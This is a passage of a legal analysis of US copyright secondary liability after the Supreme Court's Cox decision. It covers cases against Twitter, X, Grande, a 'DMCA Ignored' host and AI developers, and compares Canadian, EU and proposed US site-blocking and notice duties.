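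Her ruling on direct infringement could matter more, because *Cox* does not limit direct claims. She held that Twitter engaged in "active display" of the photographs by leaving them up after the notices. On this reasoning, passive storage becomes volitional conduct once the host ignores a takedown notice. Judge Whyte, by contrast, treated Netcom's refusal to cut off Dennis Erlich as a possible ground for contributory infringement only. Goldman thinks the Twitter ruling departs from Ninth Circuit law and conflicts with Second Circuit law. He also cites *Art Records v. YouTube*, in which another federal court in California rejected the argument that YouTube acted volitionally by refusing takedown requests.

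Judge Frimpong allowed the vicarious claim because Twitter could have removed the photographs and, according to Grecco, earned revenue from the traffic they attracted. A year earlier, a different judge in the same district had found Grecco's contributory and vicarious claims against TikTok inadequate. There, he alleged that he had sent notices, but not when he sent them or how they identified the infringing copies.

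According to Goldman, Twitter could in theory still defeat the direct claim with section 512(c), but should not qualify if it ignored valid notices. A host that had removed the photographs promptly and met the other conditions would have had a defense to all three claims. Congress meant takedown to be only a condition of the safe harbor, but if other courts follow Judge Frimpong, it will come close to being a duty for hosts, because ignoring a notice would both forfeit the defense and help prove the infringement.

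### The music publishers' suit against X

Seventeen music publishers sued X in 2023 for more than $250 million over nearly 1,700 works, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform* (2026). In 2024 Judge Aleta Trauger, a federal judge in Tennessee, dismissed their direct and vicarious claims but let part of the contributory claim continue. One surviving allegation was that X had not taken meaningful steps against "severe serial infringers," the theory that had succeeded against Cox in the Fourth Circuit.

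Ochoa's case for keeping notice and takedown depends on direct and vicarious claims being a real danger to hosts. Judge Trauger's ruling suggests that a large social network can sometimes defeat these claims without section 512, but Judge Frimpong's suggests that it will not always succeed. A platform with users nationwide has little control over which judge hears the next case, so this disagreement is itself a reason to stay within the safe harbor.

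*Cox* removed the basis for the rest of the publishers' suit against X Corp. Two days after the decision, X told Judge Trauger in its *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026) that the Supreme Court had rejected the view of contributory infringement she had relied on. According to Strachan's *Now That's What I Call…Justice?* (2026), X also said that she would have dismissed the whole contributory claim if *Cox* had been decided three years earlier. On May 11 the publishers filed a new complaint alleging inducement.

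In a brief filed on June 11, X Corp. (2026) responded that the publishers had merely relabeled their old claim, after earlier telling the court that they did not need to prove intent. Their trade association had sent notices covering more than 500,000 posts, an average of over 6,300 a week. According to X, the publishers admitted that it had removed posts and suspended repeat infringers, but complained that it had been slow and had not acted on every notice. X argued that Cox had won despite behaving worse than X.

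The publishers also cited public statements by X's owner, Elon Musk, including one that "overzealous DMCA is a plague on humanity." X complained that the publishers had left out the word "overzealous," and said that the emails by Cox's staff were far more hostile to copyright. That comparison is incomplete because X's users could read Musk's statements, while Cox's subscribers never saw the emails. Still, criticizing a law is different from inviting people to break it. X noted that nearly every successful inducement case had involved a file-sharing site built for piracy, where infringing files typically made up more than 95 percent of the traffic.

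X treated the safe harbor as a fallback defense. It said it would prove "if necessary" that the publishers' criticisms of its DMCA policy were unfounded, but that *Cox* made this unnecessary. Winning on *Cox* would have spared X a trial over how it treated repeat infringers, but not the cost of gathering evidence, since X had already produced nearly 150,000 pages of documents and the parties had taken 21 depositions.

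Judge Trauger never ruled on the new complaint. On July 16 the publishers and X asked her to dismiss the case permanently. They also asked a Texas court to dismiss a suit in which X accused the publishers of conspiring to make it license their songs at inflated rates. They did not say whether they had settled. Since X gave up its own claims too, the dismissal is not clear evidence that the publishers expected to lose under *Cox*.

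### Grande and the cost of a formal win

On April 6, the Supreme Court vacated a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision against Grande Communications, another access provider, and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*. Ochoa notes that the Fifth Circuit had used the "simple measures" test. According to TorrentFreak, the verdict at stake is $46.7 million.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away from Grande piracy*, the record labels told the Fifth Circuit on July 29 that they would not pursue the merits of their case against Grande any further. But the two sides disagreed about who should pay the costs of the case, including about $4 million that Grande says it spent on bond premiums. (A losing defendant usually posts a bond to guarantee the judgment while it appeals.) Grande therefore has a practical reason to hold out for a formal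 win, which would presumably strengthen its claim to those costs.

Section 512 played no part in the Supreme Court's order, and its repeat-infringer condition survives *Cox*. Strachan writes that *Cox* abrogated the 2018 *BMG* decision, and describes *BMG* only as the ruling that denied Cox the safe harbor. But the Supreme Court rejected only *BMG*'s rule on contributory infringement. An access provider in the Fourth Circuit that wants the safe harbor therefore still cannot wait for a court to find its subscribers liable before acting against them.

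### DISH v. Virtual Systems

DISH Network, an American pay-television company, sued the Ukrainian hosting company Virtual Systems and its owner in 2024. Virtual Systems had advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting. According to Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, DISH alleged that Virtual Systems had ignored more than 500 takedown notices while pirate services streamed DISH's programs from its servers. The defendants did not respond, so in November 2025 the federal court in Seattle entered a default judgment for $41.85 million and a permanent injunction. The award equals the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement for each of 279 works.

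The defendants did not contest the case until after they had lost it. When DISH's lawyer asked them to confirm that they would obey the injunction, their Ukrainian lawyer declined, saying they were preparing to challenge the judgment. They appealed at the end of December, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in January because it was late. In April they hired a Seattle law firm and asked the trial court for relief from the judgment. They argued that *Cox* had undermined the finding against them and that DISH had misled the court about where the infringing material was.

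The servers' location mattered because American copyright law generally does not reach infringement entirely abroad. Virtual Systems said its only American servers had been in Seattle, and an engineer who reviewed the routing data said none of the material listed in the complaint was stored there. A manager at NagraStar, which monitors piracy for DISH, replied that at least ten of the listed IP addresses had pointed to the United States and began pointing to Ukraine only after DISH sued. The registration record for those addresses last changed on September 4, 2025, about a week after DISH requested the default judgment. DISH accused the defendants of altering the information.

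In November 2026 Judge Barbara Jacobs Rothstein refused to reopen the judgment. The defendants had waited more than five months without explaining why, and they could have disputed the evidence about the servers by appearing in time. A later change in the law is also not normally a reason to reopen a final judgment. She added that *Cox* would not have changed the result, because the judgment was "independently supported" by vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court had not reviewed or altered.

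Her decision confirms that a host can owe large damages for vicarious infringement, a theory that *Cox* left unchanged, and section 512(c) would have barred those damages if Virtual Systems had qualified for it. But the decision is little guide to how a court would rule on a contested vicarious claim, because the defendants did not appear and so left DISH's allegations unchallenged. A hosting company that charges the same price for a server however customers use it could argue, as Cox did, that it gains nothing extra from infringement. DISH would have had a strong reply, that "DMCA Ignored" attracted customers who wanted to infringe, whereas Sony had no such evidence against Cox.

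The slogan might also have supported a contributory infringement claim after *Cox*, as evidence of inducement. Virtual Systems admits that it used the slogan for servers in Ukraine but denies having the policy it describes, and says that American takedown procedures do not automatically apply there. Even an American host may say that it does not follow those procedures, but offering to leave infringing material online comes close to inviting customers to upload it.

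Unlike the safe harbor's conditions, the injunction imposed a duty. DISH counted at least 176 violations in about three months. After DISH presented the order to the data center in Seattle, it evicted Virtual Systems, according to Virtual Systems' lawyer. Virtual Systems still tells customers on its website that Ukraine is "much more tolerant to copyright breaches."

### A repost and a news site

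A contributory claim based on knowledge and material contribution has also survived a motion to dismiss by Tesla, which is not a provider. James Quilici filmed a new Tesla diner with a drone, and another person posted the video on X with a credit to "WC Drone Productions." Six days later, Musk's account reposted it with a comment about Tesla's plans to open more diners. Quilici, who has no lawyer, sued Tesla. *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Josephine Staton refused to dismiss the contributory claim on September 2. She found it plausible that Musk had acted for Tesla, that the credit line showed knowledge, and that the repost materially contributed to the infringement.

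The Supreme Court's test in *Cox* refers to "the provider of a service," and Tesla was using someone else's service. Reposting a particular video is also an affirmative act that spreads it, unlike continuing to supply a customer with internet access. So the ruling may be compatible with *Cox*, although the majority's reluctance to extend secondary liability seems to apply to any defendant. Section 512(c) does not protect Tesla, because Tesla was not storing the video for a user.

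Direct liability may be widening too. Law360's *5th Circ. Diverts From 9th Circ.'s Copyright Server Test* reports that in August the Fifth Circuit refused to adopt the Ninth Circuit's server test but left in place the dismissal of claims against the news aggregator NewsBreak. Without that test, a site that only points browsers to pictures on other companies' servers faces a greater risk of being held directly liable for infringement, which makes the safe harbor for linking more valuable.

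### Rub's prediction

In *The Cox Shock*, Temple University law professor Guy Rub expects this kind of improvisation to continue. He argues that the Supreme Court rarely controls copyright law for long because it seldom returns to a subject. The Court decided its three main cases on secondary liability 21 years apart, in 1984, 2005 and 2026, and lower courts controlled the doctrine in between.

The boldest possibility he describes is that judges will treat Justice Sotomayor's concurrence as the law. They did something similar after a 2014 case about Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television. The majority there did not mention the volition requirement, but Justice Scalia's dissent endorsed it, and three appeals courts later relied on the dissent to retain it. This would be harder after *Cox*, because the majority wrote that intent can be shown "only" in two ways. It would also help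 copyright owners little against access providers, since Cox was not liable even under Justice Sotomayor's test. It could help them more against hosts, because a takedown notice to a host identifies a file and usually leads to the account that posted it. The host therefore cannot say, as Cox could, that it does not know whose infringement it is assisting.

Rub also thinks that courts may confine *Cox* to its facts, or expand the related doctrines of direct infringement, vicarious infringement and inducement to fill the gap *Cox* left. He considers expansion the most likely course. Judge Frimpong has already done some of both. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote and took a generous view of the direct and vicarious claims, but she refused to treat a failure to remove photographs as inducement.

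Rub would be very surprised if courts let intermediaries knowingly facilitate infringement without meaningful consequences. So far, access providers have largely avoided such consequences, because copyright owners have abandoned nearly all their cases against them. His prediction is more plausible for hosts, but the only support is one trial court opinion, which the judge may have drafted before *Cox*, and *Art Records* is evidence against it on direct infringement.

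Even a host that doubts Rub's view has a financial reason to keep answering notices, however. Suppose a court would award Grecco $5,000 for each of his 73 remaining photographs, or $365,000 in total, and processing notices for all 111 would have cost Twitter $20 each, or $2,220. Complying would have been cheaper if it removed more than about a 0.6 percent chance of losing.

### Nvidia's scripts and Midjourney's pictures

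AI developers have also begun to use *Cox* against secondary liability claims. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors allege that Nvidia trained language models on pirated books and helped its customers obtain the same books. Nvidia's toolkit for building models, the NeMo Megatron Framework, allegedly included scripts for downloading and preparing a dataset called The Pile. Nvidia argued that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, has many lawful uses.

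On May 5 the federal court in Oakland refused to dismiss the contributory claim. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the authors had targeted only the scripts, not the whole toolkit, and the court found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. It therefore treated them as possibly a service tailored to infringement. The ruling applies the Supreme Court's test, but the result depends on how narrowly a court defines the service. Almost any large product passes when judged as a whole, while one small component may not.

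Nvidia may still win on the facts. The Pile contains much text that is not from pirated books, including Wikipedia articles, and a tool needs only to be capable of substantial lawful use. If a customer's use of the books was fair use, there would also be no direct infringement for Nvidia to contribute to.

The image generator company Midjourney has cited *Cox* in trying to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied in an August brief that Midjourney misreads the decision, which they say does not bar claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. The studios are right about the law, but they will still need evidence that Midjourney encouraged people to make infringing pictures.

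### Why section 512(c) fits generated output poorly

A video host that fails to defeat a secondary claim under *Cox* can still raise section 512(c) as a defense, but an image generator probably cannot. The safe harbor covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user." A user who asks a model for a picture of a famous cartoon character supplies only a sentence, and the model produces the picture. Any infringement begins when the model makes the picture, before there is anything to store.

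Section 512(c) also covers some automatic processing, such as YouTube's conversion of clips that users had chosen and uploaded, so that other people could watch them. An image generator has no such clip to work from. The copies a developer makes for training fit the statute even less well, since the developer or its contractors usually choose and collect them. They are more like the files that Gary Fung's software gathered than the ones his users uploaded.

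Notice and takedown would not work well either. A film studio can identify a saved picture of its character and ask the developer to delete it, but the model may produce a nearly identical one for the next user. Blocking requests for the character might be more effective, but section 512 has no procedure for it. The safe harbor for access providers also fits poorly, because it protects companies that carry other people's material unaltered, and a model generates new material.

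Some of a developer's activities may still qualify for a safe harbor, since section 512(n) treats each one separately. If a user uploads a still from a film and asks the model to change the background, section 512(c) could cover storage of the still, but probably not the altered picture. The linking safe harbor might cover a chatbot's link to a pirated article, but not a long passage the chatbot reproduces in its answer.

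For most of what its model produces, then, a developer can use *Cox* against contributory claims but has no safe harbor against direct or vicarious ones. A vicarious claim could be serious because developers can often block requests, which suggests control, and a copyright owner might show that people subscribe to get pictures of famous characters.

*Cox* also gives developers of image generators a stronger reason to argue that their users make the pictures. If a court agrees, the direct claim fails, and *Cox* defeats any contributory claim unless the developer induced infringement or tailored its service to it. If the court decides that the developer makes the pictures, *Cox* is irrelevant and the developer will probably have to rely on fair use. The comparison with a self-service copy shop doesn't help the developer much, because the shop's customer brings the novel to copy, whereas the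 image generator's customer brings only a description and the developer's model produces the picture.

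## What a real duty on providers would look like

An American provider that ignores a copyright notice loses a defense, which hurts it only if someone can win an infringement suit against it. A Canadian provider that fails to forward a notice can owe the sender at least C$5,000, even if the subscriber turns out to be innocent. The Canadian rule is a duty in the strict sense because a provider can be sanctioned for the failure itself, and a ruling like *Cox* would leave that rule intact.

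### Canada's forwarding rule

Section 41.26 of Canada's Copyright Act requires a provider that receives a copyright owner's notice to forward it to the subscriber as soon as feasible, and to tell the sender that it has done so or why it could not. The notice must identify the work, the claimed infringement, and the internet address and time at which it happened. For six months, or a year if the owner goes to court, the provider must also keep records that would identify the subscriber. It does not have to judge the claim, remove anything or disconnect anyone. Parliament passed the rule in 2012, and it took effect in January 2015.

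Under Canada's Copyright Act, a provider that fails to forward a notice of claimed infringement owes the sender between C$5,000 and C$10,000, and the sender has no other remedy. The sender has to sue, since no government agency enforces the rule. A separate section protects providers from being held liable for infringement merely for supplying the connection, whether or not they forward notices.

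Ignoring such a duty can be expensive. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. If a court awarded damages for each notice at the Canadian rates, a provider that forwarded none of them would owe between C$816 million and C$1.63 billion, which is in the range of the jury's award against Cox. The provider could avoid this liability by forwarding the notices by email, without disconnecting any customers. A mistaken notice also does less harm than a mistaken disconnection.

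A duty to forward notices can still do some harm. In Canada, early senders added demands for money to their notices, and subscribers did not always know that they could ignore them. Parliament changed the law in 2018 so that a notice containing a settlement offer or a request for payment no longer counts as valid. The same year, in a dispute between the provider Rogers and the film company Voltage, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that providers must bear the cost of forwarding notices, but may charge a reasonable amount for identifying a subscriber under a court order.

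### Duties and exemptions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers all illegal content, including copyright infringement, and deals with liability and duties in separate chapters. The liability chapter resembles section 512. An access provider is not liable for what it merely carries, and a host is not liable for illegal content it stores if it doesn't know about it or removes it quickly after finding out. The next chapter imposes "due diligence" duties, which bind a provider whether or not it needs the liability exemptions.

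A host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content, decide on their reports diligently and tell them the outcome. If it removes something, it must give the uploader its reasons. Hosts that spread users' material to the public are called online platforms, and all but the smallest must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. This is close to the American repeat-infringer policy, except that a platform that fails to suspend these users breaks the law even if no copyright owner sues it.

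National regulators enforce these duties, and the European Commission leads enforcement for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the blue check marks it sold misled users about which accounts were genuine. The Commission did not have to show that X was liable for any illegal post.

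Even so, the EU kept takedown as a condition of the exemption from liability. The Digital Services Act requires a host to deal with a notice properly but does not order it to remove the material. A host that wrongly leaves a pirated film online risks losing the exemption, much as an American host risks losing the section 512(c) safe harbor. Access providers have few duties under the Act, such as naming a point of contact and publishing clear terms. The Act would not require a European provider like Cox to warn or disconnect anyone.

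Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is stricter, but applies only to commercial platforms, such as YouTube, that offer the public large amounts of users' uploads. Under this article, a platform communicates a work to the public when it gives access to a user's upload, so it needs a license. Without one, it is liable unless it can prove that it made its best efforts to get a license and to keep out specific works that copyright owners had told it about. It must also prove that it removed works promptly after a notice and made its best efforts to stop them from reappearing. Platforms less than three years old with annual revenue under €10 million have lighter requirements.

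Copyright owners enforce Article 17 in national courts, which award remedies under national law. Best efforts are a condition for avoiding liability rather than a standalone duty, because a copyright owner has no claim for damages if the platform tries too little but none of the owner's works appear on it. European legislators wrote both the liability and the defense into Article 17, whereas Congress wrote only the defense into the DMCA. European courts therefore cannot easily narrow the liability so far that the defense becomes unnecessary.

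The main complaint about Article 17 is that platforms can comply only by filtering uploads, and filters make mistakes. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike out the filtering provisions on this ground, but the court upheld them in 2022. It accepted that large platforms would need automatic filters, but held that filters would violate freedom of expression if they could not adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

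The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 imposes a removal duty on platforms in the United States, though not for copyright. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that do not. Christopher Mohr (2026), who heads the Software & Information Industry Association, praised the act in testimony to Congress as a precise tool for a specific harm.

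| Rule | What the provider must do | Penalty for not doing it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 (US) | Nothing, unless it wants the defense | Loss of the defense | Nobody; owners can sue only for infringement |
| Copyright Act, section 41.26 (Canada) | Forward notices and keep records | C$5,000 to C$10,000 | The sender of the notice |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Handle notices, give reasons, suspend frequent offenders | Fines of up to 6 percent of revenue | National regulators and the European Commission |
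| Article 17 (EU) | Get a license or make best efforts to keep works out | Liability for the infringement | Copyright owners |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Remove intimate images within 48 hours | Federal enforcement action | Federal Trade Commission |

### What the Register of Copyrights asked for

Shira Perlmutter, who advises Congress on copyright law as Register of Copyrights, criticized *Cox* at a Stanford Law School event on April 3, nine days after the ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026), she found it "shocking" that the Court had thrown out decades of law on secondary liability so quickly and with so little analysis, and said the justices had not fully grappled with Congress's clear intention to continue those doctrines. She was right that the majority hardly discussed evidence of that intention, but Congress never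 defined the doctrines, as Justice Gorsuch observed at oral argument.

Perlmutter's (2026) written statement to a Senate subcommittee on May 12 is much more restrained and does not mention *Cox*. It lists five subjects as ready for legislation, from radio royalties to digital locks. One is no-fault injunctions against foreign websites primarily dedicated to infringement, which would not expose access providers to damages. She wants the statute to set clear thresholds and require judges to balance the interests involved. This recommendation is older than the ruling. In October 2023 her office told six senators that more countries were adopting such injunctions and that they helped reduce infringement when courts applied them appropriately.

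She went further when senators questioned her. Complete Music Update's *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law* (2026) reports that she said the ruling was a "significant narrowing of potential secondary liability," regardless of who should have won. She also said it had changed providers' incentives to curb infringement, and that this might be an appropriate moment for legislation. According to Donaldson, she made her remark about a "hole in the law" when Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether *Cox* had changed the balance Congress struck in the DMCA. She was firmer on site blocking, telling the subcommittee that the "time is right," according to Robertson's *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy* (2026).

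Perlmutter's office formally recommends site blocking, but she only raised the possibility of writing contributory infringement into the statute and did not propose a standard. Bercu's reply in IPWatchdog overstates that suggestion when it says she noted that Congress may need to overturn *Cox*.

### The House hearing of June 30

Representative Darrell Issa's subcommittee on intellectual property took up the subject on June 30. The House Judiciary Committee's *A Midlife Crisis?* (2026) lists piracy, counterfeiting and abusive digital replicas (realistic imitations of a person's face or voice) among the hearing's topics. *Cox* was a small part of the discussion. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*, Representative Ben Cline asked Mohr whether the ruling made site blocking more urgent, and Mohr said it did for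 copyright owners. His association, whose members include publishers and platforms, takes no position on site blocking.

In written testimony, the law professor Bhamati Viswanathan (2026) argued that *Cox* makes it hard to pursue intermediaries "that exist to foster infringing activities," and that site blocking would help. But *Cox* leaves those intermediaries open to liability, since a service with no other significant use is tailored to infringement. Her point about jurisdiction is stronger, and Mohr's example of Sci-Hub, a huge collection of pirated journal articles, illustrates it. Publishers have won American judgments against Sci-Hub's founder, who avoids them by staying in Russia. No rule on contributory infringement would have changed that, but an order requiring American access providers to block the site might keep some readers away.

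Reports of the hearing differ on what Issa promised. According to the Copyright Alliance, he wanted site-blocking legislation to move "under his watch." IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) quotes him making that pledge about the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas. He introduced his own site-blocking bill in September.

### The site-blocking bills

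Site blocking had no political prospects in the United States after 2012, when Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act following heavy opposition. Van der Sar, in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*, traces its return to January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. In July 2025 Senators Tillis, Coons, Blackburn and Schiff released the Block BEARD Act. IPWatchdog describes it as an introduced bill, but CreativeFuture (2025), an anti-piracy group that welcomed the act, called it a discussion draft, and Mohr still called it that a year later.

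On September 24, 2026, Lofgren, Cline and the four senators introduced the DEFEND IP Act, which combines these two proposals and competes with Issa's American Copyright Protection Act. Van der Sar sets out the details in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* and *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*. Both bills cover access providers and DNS resolvers, which look up the numerical address behind a website's name. They differ over virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server and can make it appear to come from another country.

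| | American Copyright Protection Act | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bill number | H.R. 10364 | H.R. 10575 and S. 5529 |
| Who may have to block sites | Access providers, DNS resolvers and VPNs | Access providers and public DNS resolvers, but not companies that offer only a VPN |
| Smallest company covered | 100,000 monthly American users | 50,000 subscribers, or over $100 million in annual revenue for a resolver |
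| Compensation for a site blocked by mistake | Up to $250,000 | None |

Under both bills, a copyright owner first asks a federal court to declare a foreign site a piracy site, then asks for an order requiring named providers to block it. Under the DEFEND IP Act, a site qualifies if its operators designed it primarily for piracy, if it has no other commercially significant purpose, or if they intentionally market it for piracy. These criteria are close to the *Cox* test, with tailoring and inducement as the main elements, but the court applies them to the foreign site, and the access provider need not have done anything wrong.

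The site's operators have 20 days to respond, though the court can act without waiting for them. Before issuing a blocking order, the court must consider whether blocking is feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year and can cover a sports broadcast that has not yet begun. The court cannot require a particular blocking technique, and a provider that complies in good faith is immune from liability.

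By early October neither bill had come to a vote, and the Senate version of the DEFEND IP Act was with the Judiciary Committee. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek reelection, so someone else would have to reintroduce their bills.

### Writing contributory infringement into the statute

Codifying contributory infringement would come closest to restoring the law before *Cox*. Providers would still have no duty to act on notices, but they would again risk damages for ignoring them, so the safe harbor would regain its value as protection.

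How much value the safe harbor regained would depend on the statute's wording. If Congress enacted the old test of knowledge and material contribution, an access provider that received thousands of notices could again be liable. Justice Sotomayor's aiding-and-abetting rule would mainly affect hosts, because ordinary notices to access providers would rarely satisfy it.

Access providers object that the threat of huge damages makes them disconnect whole households based on an accusation alone. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) says it would likely oppose any such legislation, and it belongs to an alliance of library groups that joined briefs supporting Cox. Libraries have particular reason to worry because many strangers share their connections, and any of them could prompt a notice.

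Supporters can reply that Congress, unlike a court, can write the exceptions into the rule. It could exempt libraries, universities and regional internet providers, and cap the damages. With a cap of $1,000 for each subscriber whom a provider knowingly kept serving, the maximum for the roughly 57,000 subscribers in *Cox* would be $57 million, compared with about $1.5 billion under present law. This would meet much of the objection, but it might not be enough to pass a bill. Complete Music Update expects technology companies to oppose any such reform, and thinks their influence in the White House makes President Trump's support unlikely.

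### Blocking orders without a finding of fault

A no-fault injunction creates a duty only when a judge issues it. A 2001 directive requires EU countries to make injunctions against intermediaries available. In the United States, section 512(j) already provides for orders to block foreign sites, but Mohr reports that nobody has used it successfully and that copyright owners consider it practically useless. The section may also apply only to providers that would otherwise be liable, and few are after *Cox*. The new bills would remove that difficulty.

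Civil-liberties groups mainly fear that providers will block lawful sites. Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the DEFEND IP Act will encourage censorship and bad-faith attempts to block websites. Her colleague Mullin (2026), in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, says that blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Evidence supports the fear of blocking lawful sites, since unrelated sites often share a numerical address, and Mohr cites reports that Italy's blocking system accidentally cut off Cloudflare and Google Drive.

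The sponsors answer that their bill differs from earlier ones. According to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), only a court could issue an order, and only on clear evidence, and providers could choose the least intrusive way to comply. That choice helps with shared addresses, because an access provider can block a site by name instead. It helps less with DNS resolvers that serve the whole world. The advocacy group Public Knowledge says orders against these resolvers cause "global blocks," and Mohr notes that several providers left European markets rather than comply.

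Butler (2026), writing for a coalition that includes library groups, warns in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* that Lofgren's earlier bill could end the internet as we know it. This is hard to reconcile with experience abroad, since at least 50 countries allow site-blocking injunctions and the internet still works there.

Providers also say that blocking does not work. A French study that Mohr cites found that about 98 percent of people who used an alternative DNS resolver and met a block found another route. The Copyright Alliance's *When Tech Giants Cry Wolf* replies that blocking cuts traffic to the blocked sites by 80 to 90 percent. Both figures could be right, because people who have changed their DNS settings already know how to get around a block, and most users never change them. But piracy falls by less than visits to a blocked site do, because some visitors will go to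 a site that no court has blocked yet.

Libraries have raised a procedural objection that is harder to answer. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025), commenting on an early draft of Issa's bill, pointed out that the users who lose access are not in court and may lack the money to challenge an order. It also doubted that the process was constitutional, because federal courts may decide only disputes between opposing parties. Under the DEFEND IP Act, a blocked site can ask the court to change the order, but pirates rarely appear in American courts. Providers could oppose an order, but many would have little reason to, because they would be immune if they complied and could ask the copyright owner to share the cost.

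The libraries suggested that the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can bar infringing imports, hear these cases instead. Issa raised the idea in June, but an appeals court held in 2015 that the agency has no power over purely digital transmissions. Congress would have to give it that power as well.

Even a blocking law that worked perfectly would do little about the file-sharing in *Cox*, because the music passed directly between subscribers' computers. Blocking the foreign sites where people look for such files would only make piracy less convenient.

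### A duty to act on notices

Congress could instead require providers to act on notices and penalize them if they do not. Neither of the September bills would do this. Objections depend heavily on whether providers would have to only forward the notice, take the material down, or keep it from reappearing.

A duty to keep material out is the most contentious. When Tillis asked for views on DMCA reform in 2020, one idea was "notice and staydown," which would require a host to stop anyone from uploading the same work again. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Review Triggers Opposition Against Site Blocking and Staydown Requirements* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge fiercely opposed it. Public Knowledge later complained that a reform draft would have subjected every upload to mandatory filtering and effectively ended fair use online. Supporters can point to the European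 court's ruling on Article 17, which allows only filters that adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones, but it is doubtful that software can recognize a parody or a fair quotation reliably enough.

A duty to take material down already exists for intimate images, where a 48-hour deadline makes sense because the harm is severe and the image is usually easy to recognize. Copyright claims are often less clear, and a host under a strict removal duty would break the law by refusing even a mistaken notice. Mohr makes a similar point about the NO FAKES Act, whose damages can reach $750,000 per work. He says a rational company facing such sums deletes first, and that the public experiences the result as censorship. Congress could reduce excessive removal with counter-notices and penalties for false claims, but section 512 has both and hosts still have reason to remove too much.

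A duty to forward notices avoids most of these problems, and it suits access providers, which have nothing to take down. The notice goes to the account holder, who can find out more easily than Cox which member of the household is sharing films. Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions ended 98 percent of reported infringement. If that is even roughly right, a forwarding duty could achieve much of what copyright owners wanted without disconnecting anyone. Copyright owners would reply that it does nothing about subscribers who ignore every notice, and that suing those people one by one is slow and expensive.

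Small providers and libraries would probably object to the cost and the penalties. Congress could exempt libraries, as the NO FAKES Act does, but the size of the penalty would matter for everyone else. MarkMonitor sent Cox about 1,570 notices a week. At Canada's minimum penalty, a software fault that lost a week of notices could cost a provider about C$7.8 million, so an American version would need a smaller penalty or an exception for honest mistakes.
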